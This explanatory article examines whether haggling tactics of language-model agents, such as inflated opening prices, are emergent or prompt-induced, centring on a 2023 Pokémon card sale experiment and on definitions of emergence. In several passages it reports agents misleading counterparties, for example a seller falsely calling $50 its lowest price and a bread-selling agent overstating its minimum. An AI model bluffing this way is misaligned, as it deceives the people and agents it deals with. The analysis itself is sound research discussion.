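# Are the bargaining strategies of language-model agents emergent or induced by the prompt?

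## How language models are made to bargain with each other

Bargaining between language-model agents is a form of automated negotiation in which two language models, one acting for a buyer and one for a seller, exchange written messages until they agree on a price or stop without a deal. A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. It becomes an agent when someone gives it a role, a goal and the ability to send messages or offers over several turns.

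Companies already use bargaining agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that Walmart runs a platform that negotiates contracts with its suppliers. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up a marketplace for its own staff with agents on both sides of every sale. The agents closed 186 deals in a week, for just over $4,000 in total, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Research on them has grown too. Vaccaro and colleagues staged 180,098 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from competition entrants, and Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) covers a Yale University study comparing how five leading models bargain.

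In exchanges like these, agents often use unscripted tactics, which are tactics neither described nor requested in their instructions. The simplest is to open with an inflated price. Researchers disagree about where these tactics come from, and understanding the disagreement requires knowing how experimenters make two models haggle.

### Two prompts and a go-between

Each agent starts from a system prompt, the standing instructions that give it a role, a goal and rules before the exchange begins. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) gives its prompts in full. The seller's prompt gives the agent an item to sell, sets the lowest price it may accept, and limits its messages to an offer, a counteroffer, a rejection, an acceptance, or an end to the conversation. The goal wording, the phrase that states what the agent should achieve, is "to get the highest possible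 price for the item". The prompt also assigns a persona, meaning a character or manner, which is "strategic, aggressive, patient, and completely rational". The buyer's prompt mirrors the seller's.

The two models communicate only through a short program, which sends the seller's prompt to one model, forwards its reply to the other, and returns the answer. Deng and colleagues also had each agent write its plan in parentheses before every message. Their program deleted the plan before forwarding the message, so the researchers could read plans that the other agent never received, such as "Make a high initial offer to anchor the negotiation".

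A model ordinarily keeps nothing between turns. By default, according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, the programmer resends the whole conversation with each request. To write the fifth message of a sale, then, the model receives its system prompt and the four earlier messages. All the information the agent has about that sale is in text that the experimenter can read and edit. According to the guide, programmers can also write the model's earlier messages themselves, so an experimenter can insert an opening price that the model never produced and see how the bargaining continues.

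Some experimenters give agents new instructions during the negotiation. In Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues' *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the agent is given the dialogue so far, the current offer and an instruction at each turn, and the instruction changes as the talks go on. From turn 16, it tells the agent to accept any offer better than its limit. A late concession under those rules is induced by the prompt, although a reader who saw only the opening prompt might think the agent had changed its strategy on its own.

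The exchange also needs a rule for ending. Deng and colleagues let either agent end it by accepting or walking out. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had both agents name a price simultaneously in each round. If the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, the sale went through at the midpoint. After six rounds without a sale, both sides got nothing. The researchers also reminded each agent every round how many rounds remained, and this added text can push an agent to concede.

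### What each reply depends on

Four things shape every reply an agent sends: the model's trained weights, the system prompt, the other agent's messages, and random sampling.

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set inside the model during training. They stay the same throughout an ordinary bargaining experiment, and they are why two models can behave differently under the same prompt. Sometimes they affect behavior more than the prompt does. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the strength of each side's position, for instance by telling a house seller that the economy was in recession and the property had to be sold. One small model, GPT-4.1-nano, opened near the top of the seller's range however strong or weak its position was.

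The system prompt changes how a model bargains without changing its weights. When Deng and colleagues took out the word "patient" and described the agents as busy and keen to close quickly, prices moved in the seller's favor, and the seller makes the first offer. The other agent's messages also steer the model at each turn, because they become part of the text it continues. For example, a seller who asks for $50 has different text to respond to if the buyer offers $22 than if the buyer offers $38.

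Random sampling is the least obvious of the four. A model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Low values of the temperature setting favour the most likely words, and high values give more varied text, as Mistral's *Temperature* explains. On ordinary servers, answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should remove chance. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero that produced 80 different answers, because the amount of other traffic on a server changes the order in which its chips add numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran their agents at temperature 1, where chance affects the output far more.

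Two of Deng and colleagues' transcripts show that the same prompts can lead to different outcomes. In both, the seller could go no lower than $1,000 and the buyer no higher than $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000 and came down to $1,500 both times. In one run it later accepted $1,000. In the other it turned down $1,000 and then $1,050, and the buyer walked away. A single transcript can establish that a tactic occurs, but it takes many runs to measure how often it occurs and whether a change of wording affects its frequency.

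### A lamp, a $20 minimum and a $40 maximum

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $20 for a lamp, and a buyer will pay no more than $40. These limits are their reservation prices. Any price from $20 to $40 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, so this is the range of possible agreement. If the seller's limit were $40 and the buyer's were $20, the range would be empty and the right outcome would be no deal.

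At a price *p* inside the range, the seller gains *p* − 20 and the buyer gains 40 − *p*. The two gains add up to $20, so the price only determines how the $20 is divided. A sale at $30 splits it evenly. Without a sale, both gain zero. Some experimenters write this arithmetic into the prompt. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, instructs the buyer to maximise its reservation price minus the price paid, with zero for no agreement. In the typical experiment, each side knows its own limit and has to guess the other's.

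The first price a party names is its opening price, and each later move toward the other side is a concession. Suppose the seller opens at $34, the buyer answers $22, and they concede in equal steps. They meet at $28, and the seller gains $8. If the seller opened at $50 and the buyer still answered $22, they would meet at $36 and the seller would gain $16. People also tend to make a higher counteroffer after hearing a high first number. If the buyer answered $50 with $26 instead of $22, they would meet at $38 and the seller would gain $18. This effect of the first number on the final price is called anchoring.

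*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) describes psychologists' two main explanations for anchoring. One is that people start from the number they have heard and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The other is that a high number makes people think of reasons that would justify it, such as a lamp's good condition or its age.

A high opening also risks losing the sale. A buyer with a $40 limit who hears $50 may take offence, or conclude that no deal is possible, and leave. If the $34 opening always ends in a sale, it earns the seller $8 each time. The $50 opening earns $18 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, so it earns more on average if it succeeds more than four times in nine. A $90 opening is worse, because halfway between $90 and $22 is $56, which is above this buyer's limit. The seller then has to make most of the concessions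 before the buyer gives up.

Both effects are well established in people. Petrowsky and colleagues pooled 90 studies and found that ambitious first offers brought a much better price than moderate ones (a standardised difference of 1.14, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large) but also fewer deals (−0.42). In their own experiments, the recipient's anger accounted for the failed talks. *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports a warning from the Harvard professor Max Bazerman that some earlier studies left failed negotiations out of their results, which made aggressive first offers look more successful than they were.

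Agents face a similar trade-off, though its cause may differ, since a program may feel no anger. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, agents with more dominant prompts took a larger share when they reached a deal, but they reached deals less often. Opening high is one of the best-studied moves in human negotiation, so there is reason for caution about calling it new when an agent does it.

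### Where training could supply a haggling tactic

A model could have picked up the tactic at any of several stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict very large amounts of text. That text can include market scenes, negotiation manuals, sales forums and economics lectures, and to predict it well the model has to predict that sellers ask for more than they expect to get. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model on example requests and good responses, so that it answers a question or plays a part instead of merely continuing a document. These examples can matter even if they include no haggling, because they make the model treat "get the highest possible price" as a task to carry out, using whatever methods it learned in pretraining. Reward training, or reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If the score is profit from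 simulated sales, and high opening prices bring profit, training will make high openings more frequent even if nobody has described the tactic to the model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded a small open model only for its financial gain, and it became a tougher but less honest bargainer.

These sources are hard to tell apart by reading a transcript. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a study of reward training, includes a sample dialogue in which a buyer with $56 to spend on a $70 item opens at $10 and privately notes that it is starting low to test the seller. A reader of that dialogue alone could attribute the $10 offer to the reward, to advice in the pretraining text, or to the buyer's instructions. All the training stages change the same weights, and a transcript doesn't show which stage was responsible.

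### The dispute

When a seller agent opens far above its minimum price, some researchers think the model arrived at the strategy by itself. One such report concerned a simulated sale of a Pokémon card in 2023. Others point out that the prompt included an instruction to seek a high price, that the training text contains many examples of people haggling this way, or that the model may have recognised a familiar experiment. The first group favours the word "emergent", which has several meanings, and the two groups disagree partly about which one is meant.

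The same transcript can be read as evidence that a strategy is emergent or that the prompt induced it. Deng and colleagues wrote that language models are "naturally" good negotiators, by which they meant with very light prompting. Yet they described the agent as aggressive in the prompt and gave it the goal of getting the highest possible price, so a seller that asks $2,000 for something it would sell at $1,000 is doing little more than following instructions. A high opening is harder to attribute to the prompt template of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, which contains no instruction to open high or seek the highest price. A bread seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 nonetheless planned to "open high near the top of the buyer's prior range to anchor", and asked $3.20 for a loaf it could have sold for $1.32. Even so, the template presented the task as a bargaining negotiation, required a strategy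 before each message and gave the seller a rough idea of what the buyer might pay, any of which could have prompted the high opening.

The answer matters mostly for practical reasons. If a tactic depends on a phrase such as "highest possible price", a company can delete the phrase, and companies whose prompts lack it have little to worry about. If the model learned the tactic in training and the mention of a sale is enough to trigger it, the tactic will appear under untested prompts and in every product built on that model. An inflated opening price is a mild example. The bread seller went on to tell the buyer that it could not go below $2.30, almost a dollar above its real minimum, and sold at that price. A shop whose agent does this to customers will want to know whether editing the prompt can stop it.

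Editing a prompt can sometimes remove a bargaining habit that the prompt never asked for. In early trials, Deng and colleagues' agents tended to treat their minimum price as a target and to compromise on it, though no instruction told them to. The habit almost disappeared after the researchers added several sentences insisting that the minimum was absolute. A successful rewording therefore does not by itself show that the original prompt caused the behavior.

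## The 2023 card sale: an inflated opening price reported as a new strategy

The Pokémon card sale comes from Edward Junprung's *Exploring the Intersection of Large Language Models and Agent-Based Modeling* (2023). The paper is mainly about agent-based models, which social scientists have long used to simulate many simple agents that follow rules a programmer wrote. Junprung, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to see whether language models playing people could replace those rules. The paper's two demonstrations, a haggle between two agents and a murder mystery with six, both use OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

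### The sale

Junprung cast the seller as a dealer at a Pokémon convention and told it to sell a holographic Charizard card for at least $20, but to "haggle for the highest price possible". Junprung told the buyer to be rude and negotiate for the lowest possible price, but set no maximum. Both prompts required terse messages that explained the agent's reasoning. Junprung wrote the buyer's first line, which asked whether the dealer had the card, and the agents wrote the rest.

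The seller first confirmed that it had the card and asked how much the buyer would pay, without naming a price. The buyer didn't name one either, and demanded the seller's "absolute rock-bottom price". The seller answered that the card was rare and popular, and that "the lowest price I can offer is $50". The buyer called the card a glorified sticker and offered $15. The seller came down to $35. The buyer then made an "absolute final offer" of $25, which was $5 above the seller's minimum, and the seller accepted.

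Junprung counted this as a win for the seller and argued that opening at an inflated $50 had secured a higher final price. The simulation had not defined this "emergent behavior", and Junprung took it as a sign that language-model agents can "come up with novel strategies autonomously".

### What the appendix adds

After the first sale, Junprung rewrote the instructions twice to see how the outcome would change. The appendix gives all three pairs of prompts.

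| Seller's goal | Buyer's goal | Buyer told to be rude? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $20, but haggle for the highest price possible | Lowest possible price | Yes | Sold at $25 |
| Around $20 | Lowest possible price | No | Sold at $17 |
| At least $20, no matter what | Pay no more than $19 | No | No deal |

The paper's summary of these results gives the first seller's goal only as "Sell for over $20", which omits the part about haggling. The appendix includes that part, with the comment that the instruction "encourages the seller to pursue tactics that secure a higher price". This comment is hard to reconcile with the claim of autonomy, because wording that encourages price-raising tactics should be expected to produce one.

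Comparing the $25 sale with the $17 sale doesn't isolate the effect of the phrase "highest price possible", because Junprung changed several things at once. The second seller's prompt dropped both the phrase and the firm minimum, and the buyer was no longer told to be rude. Junprung attributes the lower price to the seller's room to go below $20, but also remarks that a rude buyer would lead the seller to negotiate for more than $20. The paper doesn't separate these two explanations. If the remark is right, the buyer's manner could account for some or all of the $8 difference.

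A more basic problem is that Junprung printed no dialogue for the second and third scenarios, so readers know that the second seller finished at $17 but not its opening price. It may have opened at $50 too. The published results include an opening price for only one of the three prompts, so they can't settle the dispute over whether the goal wording produced the high opening.

In the third scenario, the two limits left no price that both agents could accept, so the lack of a deal is evidence only that the agents respected their limits when those limits were firm.

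### From unscripted to invented

Junprung's case for novelty rests on a short argument whose second step goes unstated:

1. No sentence of the prompt describes opening with an inflated price.
2. A tactic that the prompt does not describe does not come from the prompt.
3. Therefore the agent invented the tactic.

The claim about the prompt's contents is literally true, since the seller's instructions do not mention opening prices, anchors or concessions. But they do contain the word "haggle", and haggling over a sale ordinarily means asking for more than one will take and coming down by stages. The seller therefore shouldn't be credited with inventing that strategy. It also had a minimum of $20 and orders to get more, so it had to open above $20 to have room to concede. The size of the gap still needs explaining, since the seller opened at $50 rather than, say, $25.

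The unstated step is false as a general rule, because a goal can produce behavior that it doesn't describe. Junprung relies on this elsewhere in the paper, writing that "The persona dictates an agent's behavior", where "persona" means the whole system prompt, including the goal. To test whether the goal produced this tactic, one could delete "haggle for the highest price possible", change nothing else, run the sale many times and count the high opening prices. If they became rarer, that would show that the prompt had induced the tactic without describing it. Later experiments tested instructions about anchoring in a similar way, but the 2023 paper doesn't include such a test.

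Even if the prompt had contributed nothing, it wouldn't follow that the agent invented the tactic, because the model could have learned it in training. More than twenty years before the card sale, *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reported three experiments in which whichever side made the first offer got the better outcome. According to Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Adam Galinsky and others later recommended that negotiators make aggressive first offers. Calling the seller's strategy novel requires some reason to think that the model had never encountered it in text, and Junprung gives none.

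The argument also leaves out another source of the seller's behavior, the other agent's messages. The seller named $50 only when the buyer pressed it for a figure. It had first asked the buyer to make an offer, whereas someone planning to anchor the price would have gone first. Some experts advise waiting for the other side's offer because it reveals information about that side's position, according to an article in Harvard Business School's *HBS Working Knowledge*. The seller therefore made two textbook moves that serve different plans. This looks more like a series of plausible replies from a dealer than a strategy worked out in advance, though a flexible human bargainer might also have changed course after a rude answer.

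In Junprung's defence, he was comparing his agents with those in older simulations, where the programmer supplies each agent's decision rules. Compared with those, it is notable that an agent haggles at all without a haggling rule, and the paper is right that nobody wrote one. If "emergent" means only that, the card sale qualifies, but it doesn't support the stronger words "novel" and "autonomously".

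### Did the $50 raise the final price?

The paper also claims that the inflated opening "resulted in securing a higher final sell price". Testing this causal claim would require running the same sale with a lower opening and comparing the final prices, but Junprung reports no such run. Researchers who study human bargaining need a great many negotiations to measure the effect of an opening. Martin Schweinsberg and three colleagues, whose research is described in *Study reveals ideal first offer in negotiations* (2023), used 26 million eBay negotiations to work out how low a buyer should start.

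High opening prices tend to raise final prices among people, but Galinsky and Mussweiler found that this advantage disappeared under some conditions. One of them was that the person receiving the offer thought about the other side's reservation price. The buyer in the card sale had asked for the seller's reservation price when it demanded a rock-bottom price, just before it heard the $50 offer. Nobody knows whether this focus protects a language model as it protects a person, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that the anchor worked.

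The figures themselves leave room for doubt. If two parties open at $50 and $15 and concede in equal steps, they meet at $32.50. The card sold for $25, because the seller gave up $25 of its opening position and the buyer only $10. As it happens, $25 is the exact midpoint between $35 and $15. A seller that had opened at $35 and split the difference would have earned the same amount, provided the buyer still answered with $15. (It might not have. A buyer that hears $35 first may well offer less than $15, and in that case the $50 did help.)

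In *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023), members of the public haggled with a GPT-3.5 Turbo agent over a used car. The agent made small concessions and tended to propose the midpoint between its own price and the other party's. Both agents in the card sale also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a shared tendency to split the difference would explain why one proposed $25 and the other accepted at once.

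### Was $50 a high price?

Junprung calls the $50 opening price inflated because it was far above the seller's $20 minimum, but it may have been low for a Charizard card. In December 2024, PriceCharting's *Charizard #4 Pokemon Base Set* listed an ungraded copy of the holographic card from the original 1999 set at about $257, and a damaged one had just sold for $137.50. Those prices date from more than a year after the experiment, and the prompt doesn't specify which Charizard card is for sale or its condition. Still, a model trained on a lot of text about Pokémon cards could open at $50 because the card is known to be valuable, without any plan to lower the price later.

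The seller's messages fit this reading at least as well as the strategic one. The seller justified the $50 by citing the card's rarity and popularity, and later added that such cards had risen steadily in value. Junprung had asked the agents for reasoning, but they gave it in their messages to each other, where it served as sales talk, so there is no private record of why the seller chose $50.

A later experiment, reported in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), did record a seller's plan. The seller, whose goods cost it 40 units of an invented currency, opened at 80 and wrote that this would "give myself room to negotiate down" while appearing to make big concessions. The plan connects the high opening price to the later concessions, though it doesn't prove what caused the offer. It also helps that the currency was invented, because the model had no market value to recall.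 In the card sale, the link between the $50 and the concessions that followed is Junprung's interpretation.

### "The lowest price I can offer"

When the buyer asked for the lowest price the seller would take, the seller said $50, although its instructions set the minimum at $20. That answer was false, and so was its next statement, that it could "go as low as $35". Junprung describes the inflated price as a strategy but doesn't mention that the seller's answer was false.

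Nobody had told the seller to lie. In the same paper's murder mystery, by contrast, Junprung instructed the killer to "Mislead and lie to everyone to avoid getting caught". The card seller had only its goal and a buyer asking for its lowest price. A truthful answer of $20 would have left it no room to bargain. It could have declined to answer, or asked for $50 without calling it the lowest price. But the goal and the buyer's question together made a false answer useful, and a company that wrote the same prompt for a sales agent might not have foreseen that.

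A claim can be useful without being calculated. The car seller in Schneider and colleagues' study made similar claims even when they didn't help it. In one conversation it called $10,000 its final offer, then $9,500, then $9,000, as the buyer kept inventing faults in the car. People say things like "my final offer" when they haggle, and a model can reproduce such phrases without regard to whether they are true.

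Newer models also make misleading claims about their limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a language model grade how truthful agents were about their own reservation prices, on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means fully helpful even at the agent's own expense. The averages for five models ran from about 1 to 1.8. Agents that knew the other side's limit misled it about their own and still got the smaller share of the gains. If many models bluff about their minimum, and the bluff often doesn't help them, the card seller's bluff is better described as a common feature of how these models haggle than as a strategy one agent discovered.

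### One conversation per scenario

Junprung reports a single outcome for each set of prompts. According to the paper's footnotes, the length of a conversation can vary because of the temperature setting, so a second run of the same sale could have gone differently. The remark about rude buyers suggests that Junprung ran more trials than the paper describes, but he does not report how many, or what share of sellers opened high.

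The study by Schneider and colleagues gives some idea of how much the outcome can vary from one conversation to the next. All their participants faced a seller with the same prompt, and the agreed prices averaged about $21,700 with a standard deviation of $11,300. That spread overstates how much the model varies by chance, because much of it came from the buyers, who were 41 different people or pairs of people with very different skills. The study does make it less likely that the $50 opening price was a fluke, because the same model family also opened high when the researchers were testing their prompt. But they had told it to "maximize the price" and "Negotiate hard", and had stated a price range of $10,000 to $50,000. Because the two experiments share a model and a goal, either could explain the high opening in both.

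The card sale does show that, in 2023, a model given a price floor, a goal and no list of steps could haggle through to a deal. It asked for well over its minimum, cut its price in stages and never went below the floor. Junprung found that OPT, a model from Meta, and openly available versions of OpenAI's models rambled or went off topic. He credits GPT-3.5-turbo's fluency to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgments of its replies. That is a guess, since the models also differed in other ways. If it is right, the seller's behavior came partly from training done before anyone wrote the prompt.

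Nobody can now do the missing runs by ordinary means. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the mid-2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo in September 2024 and scheduled the last remaining version for shutdown on October 23, 2026. By November, that version was no longer on OpenAI's list of models awaiting retirement. Junprung's code and prompts are public, so anyone can run a repaired version of the experiment on a newer model, but the result would not establish why the original model produced a $50 asking price.

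## What "emergent" and "induced by the prompt" can mean

People use "emergent" for at least five different claims, and one can be true of a tactic while the rest are false. "Induced by the prompt" is just as imprecise. Rerunning the card sale a thousand times would show how often the seller opens high, but not whether a high opening counts as emergent.

Junprung's paper uses "emergent" in two ways. In the introduction, it refers to what many agents do together in older simulations, where their interactions produce "emergent behaviors at the system level". In the discussion of the card sale, it refers to one seller's opening price.

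### Five claims behind one word

Someone who calls a bargaining tactic emergent may mean any of these:

1. The prompt doesn't state the tactic, which makes it unscripted.
2. The goal doesn't imply the tactic. A competent bargainer who wanted only what the goal wording names would have no particular reason to choose it in that situation.
3. The tactic arises only from interaction. No agent shows it, or leans toward it, when an experimenter tests that agent alone.
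4. The tactic is absent from the training data. The model never met an example or a description of it.
5. The ability behind the tactic appears only as models grow. Small models lack it and large ones have it.

Anyone can check whether a tactic is unscripted by reading the prompt, but the result means little. Prompts are short, so almost everything an agent writes, including its greeting, is unscripted.

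Whether the goal implies a tactic depends on the situation as well as the wording. If the lamp seller with a $20 minimum faces a buyer who can make counteroffers, opening at $50 may well serve the goal of getting the highest price. If the seller can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer and has reason to think the buyer's limit is about $40, asking $50 defeats that goal. An agent that asked $50 in both situations would be using a tactic that its goal supports in only the first.

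The claim about interaction is the usual one in the study of complex systems. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) apply it to conventions, such as a shared name for an object. They call a convention emergent when agents have "purely local incentives" to match whichever partner they meet, and the whole group comes to agree without a central authority arranging it. A seller's first asking price can't be emergent in this sense if the seller names it before hearing anything from the buyer.

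Some researchers use "emergent" to describe a kind of experiment rather than a behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook, sorts simulations by how much the researchers prescribe. In the most prescribed simulations, every agent has a persona, an objective and a protocol. The textbook calls a simulation emergent when the researchers assign no roles and watch what social structure forms. Haggling experiments are near the prescribed end, although the textbook adds that prescribed systems also regularly show behaviour nobody designed.

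Absence from the training data is the hardest claim to establish. Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, and the answer depends on how specifically one describes the tactic. GPT-3.5-turbo's training data may contain no sentence offering a Charizard to a rude stranger for $50, but it very likely contains text about sellers who start high. Van Duijn and colleagues warn of "a thin line between emergence and retrieval", because when agents settle on a norm, an observer can't easily tell whether they worked it out together or recalled it.

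### Abilities that appear as models grow

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

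Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produces the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility, but thought it was at best an incomplete explanation.

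Scoring explains many of the reported jumps but probably not all. Berti and colleagues argue that counting wrong digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. They also cite experiments in which jumps remained under smoother scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes some jumps to chance. Copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't. A graph with one copy per model size jumps when it moves from a copy that didn't learn the task to one that did. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sudden gains during the training of small models, when a model learned which earlier words to use for a task.

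None of this applies to the card sale, which used one model. To show that high openings emerge with scale, someone would have to give the same prompt to models of several sizes from one family and find that only the larger ones open high. Even then, a small model might fail to open high simply because it can't hold a conversation.

### Stricter definitions from philosophy and complexity science

The philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system "weakly emergent" if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation" (quoted in Baker, *Emergence and Simulation*). This definition doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the feature surprising. The usual example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. The rule is simple, but one often has to run it step by step to learn what a starting pattern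 will become.

The exact words of a negotiation pass this test easily, since nobody knows how to get a seller's next sentence from the weights and the prompt except by running the model. But a reply that merely obeys an order passes it too. The test becomes more useful when applied to a pattern in the negotiation, and there the card sale does poorly. Anyone who has read "haggle for the highest price possible" can guess, without running anything, that the seller will ask for more than $20. (Such a guess isn't a derivation from the weights, so a strict follower of Bedau might let the high opening through.)

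Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that a weakly emergent feature must be compressible as well as underivable without simulation. A feature is compressible if a description shorter than a full listing can capture it. The seller's pattern of opening high and conceding in stages is compressible, but its precise wording mostly isn't.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reserves the word "emergence" for cases in which a model has formed a simpler internal organisation that explains its success. Surprise, or the mere lack of specific training, is not enough. The paper also separates two routes to complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as molecules that together flow as a liquid, complex structure comes from simple parts following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, it comes from a complex environment that the system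 has absorbed. Language models belong to the second group because they absorb vast amounts of text. An impressive performance is therefore weak evidence of emergence, since the structure may have come from that text. Opening high is so widely described that a model may well have learned the tactic this way, and a transcript alone can't rule that out.

### Five ways a prompt can induce a tactic

"Induced by the prompt" covers several relations between text and behaviour, and each suggests a different change that should weaken the tactic.

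| Relation | Example | Change that should weaken the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction dictates it | An order to open at twice the minimum price | Delete the order |
| The goal implies it | "Get the highest possible price" | Give the agent a different goal |
| A persona or market framing suggests it | "You are a Pokémon card dealer" | Describe the same exchange without a dealer or a market |
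| The other agent's messages draw it out | A buyer who demands the rock-bottom price | Replace the buyer's messages |
| The model recognises a known experiment | "You are participating in a public goods game" | Keep the rules but disguise the experiment |

Only a dictated tactic is scripted. The other four relations can all produce tactics that no sentence of the prompt describes.

A persona such as "card dealer" does not give the model a goal, but it can lead the model to talk like a dealer, including in the prices it asks. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) places such wording between explicit instructions and training. A phrase like "you are in a Japanese listening bar" implies that some behaviour is out of place, and the model has to fill in the details from what it learned in training.

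Even if nothing in the seller's prompt induced a tactic, the experimenter may have strongly influenced it through the buyer's prompt. The card seller, for example, named $50 only after the buyer had pressed it, and the buyer was following Junprung's instructions.

Recognition requires both a prompt that resembles a published experiment and a model trained on text about that experiment. Every row in the table also depends on both the prompt and training, though less visibly. A prompt works only on a trained model, since an untrained network would answer "get the highest possible price" with gibberish. Asking whether a tactic came from the prompt or from training is therefore a false choice. Researchers can instead test whether the tactic becomes rarer or weaker when they change the wording and keep the same model.

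### Hard cases

Suppose a shop owner tells a new salesman only to get the best price he can, and he asks $50 for a lamp he could sell for $20. The tactic is unscripted, because the owner never mentioned opening prices. But her instruction also induced it, because he would have asked for $30 if she had told him to charge everyone $30. He picked up the tactic from an older colleague, so people wouldn't say he invented it, but they wouldn't call it mindless either.

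There is even less reason to call an agent's strategy original when the prompt tells it to haggle, because the word names the practice. An instruction can also imply steps it doesn't mention, as a request for an omelette implies breaking eggs. The card seller's high opening offer falls somewhere between dictated and implied.

Now suppose the prompt includes only the agent's role, selling a lamp, and an instruction not to accept less than $20. If the agent asks for $50, the prompt contains no price goal that could explain the number. The seller's role might explain it, and so might the minimum, which suggests that a higher price would be welcome. The bread-selling agent that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran is close to this case.

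Anagnou and Salge discuss a commercial version, in which a firm tells its buying agent to "get a good deal" while the agent also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score attached, so how the agent weighs them depends largely on its training. Anagnou and Salge call what the model brings to the task an "emulated stake", meaning that it acts as though something matters because people in its training text acted that way. A high opening offer from an agent with no price goal would be good evidence of such a stake. The stake comes more from the agent than from the experimenter, which is what many people mean by "emergent", but it is probably not new, because its most likely source is the training text.

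A group of agents can also develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which two agents at a time each pick one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. It simulates large groups by recording how likely a model is to pick each word after every possible recent history, then drawing choices from those probabilities. Agents based on GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African" when tested alone, but groups of them settled on "African" more often than not, from about 63% of runs in the smallest groups reported to every run in the largest.

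A single run in which two neutral agents end up on the same word would prove little, because chance could have picked the word. But no agent alone had the lean that appears across many runs. That lean satisfies the claim about interaction, and it comes closer than the card sale to what Berenstain and Krakauer and colleagues require, because a fairly simple table of responses predicts what the group will do. The table describes the agents' responses, not anything inside the network. Interaction can matter even in a pair. Two Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" reached the same word every time, but Llama agents often lean toward one word before the game starts, so one or both may already have favoured that word.

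Yet the experimenter also influenced this outcome. Anagnou and Salge point out that the prompts in games of this type reward matching, and that theorists already knew such rewards produce conventions. The prompt induced the agreement but not the choice of word, so "induced" and "emergent" each correctly describe a different feature of the outcome.

The last case is a chess program that finds a move no commentator expected. Its programmers gave it the rules and the aim of winning, but didn't script the move. If the program learned only by playing against itself, it didn't copy the move from a human game either. By those standards, there is far better reason to call this move emergent than the $50 opening. But if the move is the best one available, it follows entirely from the rules and the aim. It was just hard to find, and the program may have searched millions of positions to do so.

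### Unscripted and induced at once

As the salesman and the chess program show, a tactic can easily be both unscripted and prompt-induced, which the debate over the card sale overlooks. A tactic is unscripted if the prompt doesn't spell it out, and one can check this by reading the prompt. To find out whether the tactic is prompt-induced, one has to change the prompt, run the agent again and see whether the tactic changes. The card seller's high opening may well have been both.

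Calling a strategy "induced" is a claim that it depends on particular wording in the prompt, and that claim can be false. In *LLM Rationalis?*, for example, GPT-4.1-nano's high opening did not depend on how strong a position the prompt described. The term would be trivial if it meant only that a strategy depends on having a prompt or would change under some other prompt, because both are true of anything an agent does.

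The opposite mistake is to conclude that a tactic is independent of the prompt because it persists after one phrase is deleted. Deng and colleagues' prompt, for example, included both a price goal and an aggressive persona, and either might be enough to produce a high opening offer. If so, deleting only one of them would change little, and an experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the prompt didn't cause the high offer.

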